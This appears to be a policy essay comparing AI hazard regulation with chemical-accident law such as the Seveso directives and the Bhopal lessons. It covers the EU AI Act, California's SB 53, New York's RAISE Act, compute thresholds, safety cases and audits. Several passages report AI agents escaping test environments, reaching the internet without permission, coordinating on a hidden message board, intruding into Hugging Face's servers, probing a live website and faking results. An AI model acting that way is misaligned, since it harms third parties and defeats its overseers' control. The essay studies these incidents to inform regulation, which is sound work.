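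An experiment in October suggests that the problem is not limited to OpenAI. The research company Trajectory Labs gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. About 40 of them began probing the live website of the research group Epoch AI, according to AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* (2026). When the researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the site, some agents found the real one again. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not confirm this. The instructions made such behaviour more likely, so the experiment doesn't show how often agents would behave this way in normal use.

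### Objections to the comparison

Some researchers accept the lessons of industrial disasters but reject the idea of AI as a future disaster. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) name Bhopal among the catastrophes whose hazards were well known beforehand. They argue that organisations developing AI repeat six old mistakes: they underestimate risk, reward growth over safety, constantly rush, suppress bad news, assume that safe components make a safe system, and leave operators to take the blame. One of their examples is the Uber test car that killed a cyclist in 2018. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, although the automated system had also failed to recognise the cyclist.

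Kroll and colleagues reject questions that treat AI itself as the potential disaster, as well as questions about hypothetical future inventions. They think such questions distract from harm that AI systems already do, especially to marginalised people. In their view, safety depends on how software, staff and incentives interact in a particular organisation, so nobody can establish it by testing a model alone.

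This is a strong objection to forecasts about machines that do not exist. It is weaker for the Hugging Face intrusion, because that involved existing models and several of the six mistakes describe it well. Governments also may not have to choose between the two approaches, since the Seveso directives combine them. The directives list substances by the harm they can do, wherever they are, and then require each operator to show how it manages them.

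Others think AI is too different for such comparisons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Critics of that comparison say that AI has far more uses, is harder to detect, and develops quickly and unpredictably, and that experts disagree about how dangerous it is. All of these points apply to a comparison with chemicals too. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even where it fails, because it helps to know in advance that a policy will not transfer.

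### Mechanism, evidence and precursors

Chemists could write down the reaction that produces TCDD, and another laboratory could repeat it, whereas AI developers cannot reliably predict what a new model will be able to do. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) notes that specific abilities can seem to appear suddenly as models grow. OpenAI identified the causes of the July intrusion only afterwards, and with some uncertainty. The mechanisms behind AI agents' hazards are less well understood than those of chemicals in general, but about as well understood as those of the ICMESA reactor before the accident, when nobody had foreseen how a batch could overheat.

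Weapons are a different case because the hazard is older than AI. Scientists know how a pathogen or a nerve agent kills. AI may increase the risk by helping more people make one, but scientists don't know how many more. Weapons also differ from chemical accidents in intent. Nobody at Seveso was trying to cause a release, whereas someone who wants to build a weapon will look for gaps in any safeguard.

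AI hazards most resemble chemical hazards before Seveso and Bhopal in who holds the evidence about them. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI held the records of what its agents had done, much as ICMESA and Union Carbide had held the key facts about their plants. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days, and OpenAI decided that their inquiry would cover only 7 to 13 July. They say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what their report notes.

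OpenAI traced the intrusion to its agents on 20 July and announced this the next day. Givaudan was slower in 1976, taking at least four days to tell the Italian authorities about the dioxin after learning of it. But Hugging Face had already disclosed the break-in on 16 July, without knowing that OpenAI's agents were responsible.

Nobody outside the companies knows how many such incidents there have been. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, has documented 44 in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder. METR wants independent investigators to have access to the models and training data. OpenAI and Anthropic may have tens of thousands of agent breaches to look into, according to ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI*, and if that is roughly right, the public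 record covers a tiny share of them.

The evidence on weapons is less concentrated, because outside researchers can run trials like Active Site's. These researchers still depend partly on the industry. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, helped fund Active Site's trial, though the funders had no authority over the trial's design.

AI agents have had clear precursors, the smaller failures that show how a larger one could happen, and the resemblance to Bhopal is close. In late May, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and other agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and on-call staff decided the tests could continue. The agents' activity then caused an outage. OpenAI's security team rebuilt the affected service, which happened to wipe the message board, and the tests resumed.

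The leaders handling that response did not know about the message board or understand what it meant. By 11 July the agents were running code on Hugging Face's servers. As in the disasters that Barry Turner studied, different people knew different parts of the warning. But a list of incidents, like Turner's accident reports, cannot show how likely a catastrophe is.

The comparison on precursors mostly fails for weapons, because the precursors of a biological attack are harder to recognise than those of a chemical accident. In September 2026 Anthropic reported five cases in which researchers had tried to use its chatbot for potentially dangerous work with viruses or toxins, according to Digi24. Legitimate laboratories do similar experiments to prepare for pandemics. A leaking valve is a fault whatever the operator intended, but a vaccine researcher and a terrorist can ask a chatbot the same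 question.

### Place, speed and recovery

Most AI hazards have no equivalent of a threshold quantity, because no stock on a single site limits the harm.

| | Where harm can occur | What limits it | What people can restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic release from a plant | On the site and downwind or downstream | Stock on site, weather | Some of the land |
| Chemical weapon | Around the place of release | Amount someone can make | Much the same |
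| Engineered virus | Wherever infected people travel | Immunity, vaccines, isolation | Normal life, perhaps after years |
| Cyberattack by agents | Any connected system with a weakness they can use | Computing power, access, defenders | Most systems, but not the secrecy of stolen data |
| Agents out of control | Wherever they can run or reach | Computing power, ability to shut them down | Depends on who controls the computers |

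Among the AI hazards, only chemical weapons closely resemble an industrial release in location and physical limits. Agents do need computers to run on, which gives their operator some control. OpenAI could isolate its model because the agents were running on its own systems. It could not have done so if they had copied the model to computers elsewhere, and no developer can recall a model that the public has downloaded.

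The comparison is less one-sided on speed. The tank at Bhopal emptied in about two hours, while the agents were active for eleven days between rebuilding their message board on 8 July and the alert on 19 July. People therefore had more time to stop the agents than to stop the gas, but they did not use it. AI hazards do, however, spread faster from one place to another. Two chemical plants rarely fail on the same day for the same reason, whereas an agent that found a way through OpenAI's defences could share it with hundreds of others. Kolt and colleagues also note that a defect in one widely used model can appear in every product built on it.

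AI hazards also change faster than researchers can measure them. MIC was the same substance in 1984 as in 1969, whereas the models in Active Site's trial date from the summer of 2025 and newer ones were available before the results appeared in February 2026. BASF's tests of its fertiliser at Oppau had gone out of date in much the same way.

AI hazards only partly resemble chemical hazards in how well society can recover from them. Deaths are irreversible in both cases. But the damage from a toxic release stays roughly where the wind or water carried the chemicals, so the rest of the country can send doctors and clean-up crews. After the July intrusion, engineers could replace stolen passwords and rebuild servers. A virus that spreads between people, however, could overwhelm many countries at once and leave few able to help the others.

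This is why some researchers think waiting for conclusive evidence would repeat the old mistake. Kolt and colleagues argue that by the time people properly understand what AI systems can do, it may be too late to intervene effectively. They compare this with closing borders in a pandemic, which works best early, when officials know least. Sella Nevo of RAND takes the same view of biological weapons. In Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, he accepts that nobody knows how fast AI's abilities in biology will advance, but says "the window for building preventive infrastructure is open now".

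Those who consider AI too uncertain for such conclusions can point to experts' poor predictions for Active Site's trial. In a survey, specialists and experienced forecasters expected 12 per cent of the internet group and 27 per cent of the AI group to finish the core tasks. Only 6.6 per cent of the internet group and 5.2 per cent of the AI group did. The experts had overestimated both how easy the work was and how much AI would help. The case for acting early is strongest for an engineered virus, because it could spread beyond anyone's control. It is weaker for cyberattacks like the one in July, because most of the damage is repairable and each incident gives defenders better evidence.

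## Which AI rules came before a mass-casualty event, and what do they share with chemical law?

The European Union and three American states have passed binding laws on the most capable AI models, although no such model is known to have caused mass casualties. Most of these laws were passed before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Like the Seveso directives, these laws require companies to study their own hazards and report to an authority.

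### Laws passed before July 2026

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, have applied since 2 August 2025. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains that every developer of such a model must publish a summary of the material used to train it. Most must also keep technical documentation, although some open-source models are exempt if they pose no "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm. Developers of models that do pose a systemic risk must also test them for weaknesses, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from cyberattack.

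The European Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the Act's rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as recruitment, but left the duties for general-purpose models in place.

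California enacted Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. The law's definition of such a risk includes incidents with 50 or more deaths or more than $1 billion of theft or damage, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). A year before SB 53, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that SB 53 itself became weaker after the technology industry lobbied against it.

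New York also weakened its RAISE Act. The legislature passed it in 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December after lawmakers reportedly agreed to changes, according to the law firm A&O Shearman. She signed the final version on 27 March 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The 2025 version prohibited developers from releasing models that posed a risk of critical harm, according to AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* lists no such ban among the final Act's main duties. Developers must comply from 1 January 2027.

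Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. It resembles the other two state laws but adds independent audits, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. The bill was law by mid-September 2026, when Jefferson Public Radio mentioned it. The legislature probably passed it before the July intrusion, since the session normally ends by the end of May, but the governor may have signed it afterwards.

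### Voluntary commitments

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. No court can enforce it. Company safety frameworks also began as voluntary promises. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) reports that by late 2024, 16 companies had promised to publish a framework and four had done so. California's law now requires large developers to publish one, and they can be fined for not following it.

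The EU's code of practice of July 2025 falls between the two. Companies choose whether to sign it, and signing is one way to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft are among the signatories.

Voluntary standards can also affect what courts expect. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 American case about a tugboat without a working radio. Tugboats commonly went without one, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care because a radio cost little compared with the lost cargo. A judge could similarly decide that a careful AI company would have followed a published standard. But lawsuits usually come after the harm, and the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme expelled no company in its first decade for ignoring its codes.

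### Comparison with the Seveso regime

| | Seveso III, upper tier | EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Tonnes of dangerous substances | Presumed above 10^25 training operations; the Commission can add others | California and New York: above 10^26 operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue |
| Notification | Before construction or operation | Within two weeks of reaching the threshold | New York: registration; California: none |
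| Hazard analysis | Operator identifies possible major accidents | Developer tests the model and assesses its risks | Developer assesses catastrophic risks |
| Safety report | Authority examines it before start-up | Only under the voluntary code, with no approval needed | Public report at release, with no approval needed |
| Independent inspection | Normally every year | Commission may evaluate a model | Illinois: outside audits |
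| Incident reporting | As soon as practicable | Without undue delay | California: 15 days; New York: 72 hours |
| Public information | Basic facts online; safety report on request | Summary of training material | Frameworks and release reports online |
| Power to stop operation | Authority must prohibit use if measures are seriously deficient | Commission can restrict or withdraw a model | California and New York: none |

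The largest difference is the timing of official control. Unlike the operator of a new upper-tier chemical site, an AI developer can release a model without waiting for any authority's verdict, and may have been using it internally for months by then.

The July intrusion also began in internal use, and it is unclear how far the EU's law covers such use. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the incidents have raised doubts about whether the Act applies to models that escape from testing. Some lawyers think it applies only to models already on the market. A Commission official told Punto Informatico (*Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*) that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

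On that reading, the Act could penalise a developer after an escape but could not require it to secure its test computers beforehand. A similar chemical law would apply only once the gas had left the site. The state laws go further in one respect, by requiring large developers to send regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

The American rules on reporting incidents have a different gap. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that, according to California, the Hugging Face intrusion did not meet SB 53's threshold for a report. Most of the law's categories of reportable incident require a death, an injury or a catastrophe, whereas an accident can count as major under Seveso III even if it hurts no one. California's threshold therefore excludes many of the precursor incidents that would help officials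 prevent something worse.

New York's shorter deadline would not solve this problem if its definition of an incident is equally narrow. The state does let the public report suspected incidents, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). That could help when, as in July, the victim notices the intrusion before the developer. But the reports are confidential, so people elsewhere may learn little from them. Narayan (2026) proposes in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that states exchange the reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use.

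### Why operations are a weaker measure than tonnes

Training compute is the number of calculations a developer uses to create a model. For a language model it is roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) multiplied by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens takes:

6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 operations

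This model would pass the EU's threshold but reach only about an eighth of the American one.

The amount of chlorine stored at a site limits how much can escape, but the computing power used to train a model does not limit the harm it can do, because a developer or user can run thousands of copies of it. The computing power used to run those copies, which was exceptionally large in the July intrusion, does not count towards either threshold.

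The compute needed for a given ability has also been falling, whereas the toxicity of a tonne of chlorine stays the same. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. If that continued, developers could match today's 10^26-operation model after 32 months with about 6 × 10^24 operations, which is below both thresholds.

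The compute thresholds are the same for all training, although a small model trained on biological data might be more dangerous than a large one that writes advertisements. Seveso III deals with a similar problem by giving some substances, such as MIC, their own thresholds.

Before training starts, a developer can estimate how much compute it will use but cannot yet test what the model can do. This makes compute useful for deciding which companies must notify the authorities, even though it is a poor guide to how dangerous their models are.

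The EU already allows for evidence other than compute. Kierans and colleagues list the Act's other criteria, including a model's test performance, its autonomy and whether at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. They think it is unclear which combination would lead the Commission to designate a model below the compute threshold. More precise rules would set thresholds for particular abilities, such as breaking into a protected network without help. These would work more like the list of named substances, but a test can miss an ability that users later discover.

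Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that regulation should be triggered by how much a company spends on AI research and development. Spending is harder to split up than a training run. The states' revenue test is also based on the company, but it is a weaker measure because it could exempt a new firm that builds a dangerous model before it has many customers. Chemical law does not exempt small firms that store large amounts of dangerous substances.

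The two tiers of the Seveso regime suggest a way to combine these measures. Compute or spending could determine who has to notify the authorities and test their models, and the test results could determine who has the heavier duties.

### Safety cases for AI models

Buhl and colleagues proposed in 2024 that AI developers should write safety cases, which they define as structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given context. The reviewer assumes that the system is unsafe unless the argument is convincing. The proposal borrows directly from older industries such as energy, petrochemicals and transport, where safety cases spread after accidents between the 1960s and 1980s led people to doubt that following design rules was enough.

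An AI company's safety framework is like a chemical operator's prevention policy, because it sets out how the whole organisation will manage risk. A safety case is closer to the Seveso safety report, because it applies the policy to a particular system and has to show that the system is safe. The state laws require frameworks but not full safety cases.

Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case with an illustrative objective that the chance of a model causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths must be below 1 in 10 million a year. A developer would need about 30 million years of operation without such an event to show this from experience alone with 95 per cent confidence. A chemical engineer faces the same problem but can calculate a small risk from the known failure rates of valves and pumps. AI developers have no comparable data on how their safeguards fail.

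The simplest argument in the sketch is that the model lacks the ability to cause serious harm. This argument has become less convincing for cyberattacks since OpenAI's agents took control of another company's machine. A developer would now have to argue that its safeguards work or that the model will not use its abilities harmfully. In 2024, Buhl and colleagues said nobody yet knew how to establish this reliably for much more dangerous systems.

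Developers have since tried parts of the method. Google DeepMind said in September 2025 that it reviews safety cases before releasing models that reach certain danger levels. The following month, Anthropic argued in a pilot report that the risk of sabotage by its models was very low but not completely negligible, and METR reviewed the report. Signatories to the EU's code commit to reporting, for each model, why the risks are acceptable and what would make that explanation invalid. This is close to a safety case, but the developer doesn't need the Commission's approval to release the model.

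Critics say that safety cases in other industries give false assurance, because good ones are hard to write and review. Buhl and colleagues accept that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective. They defend safety cases mainly on the grounds that making an argument explicit exposes its weak points. In a safety case for its July test, OpenAI would have had to claim that the agents could not reach the internet, and a reviewer could have asked for the evidence.

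### Management-based regulation of AI

Cary Coglianese, whose work with David Lazer compared ways of regulating firms, has since applied the same reasoning to AI. In *Leashes, Not Guardrails* (2025), he and Colton Crum argue that AI is too varied and changes too quickly for fixed rules about what a system may do. They prefer management-based regulation with human oversight. They compare this to a dog's leash, which gives the dog some freedom but protects other people only if someone holds it.

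The most advanced AI models fit the conditions in Coglianese and Lazer's earlier work fairly well, because officials cannot measure the risk of a catastrophe directly and developers know much more about their models than any regulator does. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) defends SB 53 on similar grounds. The law trusts companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, while the government checks their claims. This approach is also meant to give lawmakers better evidence for later rules.

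Companies may produce documents without becoming safer. Kierans and colleagues cite research finding that formal compliance in Japan's nuclear industry hid the "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable facts before the Fukushima disaster of 2011. Coglianese and Lazer's model predicts a similar problem whenever precautions cost a firm more than they save it. Precautions against AI catastrophes are likely to do so, since most victims would be outside the company. An open letter to EU leaders, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), makes the related complaint that the Act's heaviest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves.

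Independent audits are the usual proposal for checking AI companies' claims. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) would give auditors access to confidential records, staff and the inner workings of models, and describes four levels of assurance. The first is current best practice. The second, which relies less on what companies say, is the paper's near-term goal for the leading developers. The two highest levels, including the one at which auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, are not yet feasible.

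Brundage and colleagues also warn that audits could become a box-ticking exercise, and that a finding can be out of date within days or weeks. A yearly Seveso-style inspection would therefore be too infrequent by itself. They propose continuous monitoring, with extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident.

Auditors also need agreed standards to check against. Chemical inspectors can use established engineering codes for tanks and relief valves, but AI has few equivalents. Without such standards, a company could follow its framework fully and still be unsafe because its requirements are too weak.

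This is a good reason to revise the rules as standards improve, but not to have none. The first Seveso Directive came seven years before American chemical engineers published their elements of process safety management, and the accident reports it required helped shape later rules. AI laws could have the same benefit, but only if developers have to report incidents like the one at Hugging Face.

### Responses to the 2026 incidents

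The Commission sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026, three or four weeks after its powers began. The start of those powers explains the timing, but it later asked OpenAI and Anthropic specifically about their agents. Uuk reports that the Commission wants to know how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU and what the companies have changed since.

On 9 September California passed two laws that set registration and independence rules for AI auditors. The laws do not require any developer to have an audit, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* points out. Nine days later, Newsom ordered officials to recommend tougher rules. Jefferson Public Radio describes the order as a response to the incidents and public alarm about them.

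The recommendations came out on 18 November. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that they include safety standards set by the state, compulsory independent testing and a power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. They would also let the state limit the use of AI systems to design their own successors. The legislature would still have to enact these proposals.

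Congress is considering similar powers. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Its sponsors had a draft by 4 June, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), so the bill did not begin as a response to the July intrusion. They introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI announced that its agents were responsible.

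The bill's original text could have weakened the existing laws because it would have stopped states from adding new duties on audits, risk transparency and incident reports. On 19 November one of the bill's sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed letting stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Congress had still passed no comprehensive AI law by 2 December, when Keith described the debate in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

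Regulation can come before a disaster. The EU, California and New York all finished their AI laws before the intrusion of July 2026, which itself is not known to have injured anyone. The EU is the clearest example, because its 2024 Act already included the power to take a model off the market.

A weaker version of the claim fits the American states better. Before the incidents, California and New York required companies to plan, publish and report, but rejected or removed rules that could have stopped a model's release or forced a shutdown. California's governor vetoed a bill that included one such rule. He returned to the idea of a shutdown power two years later, only after AI agents had attacked other organisations' computers.
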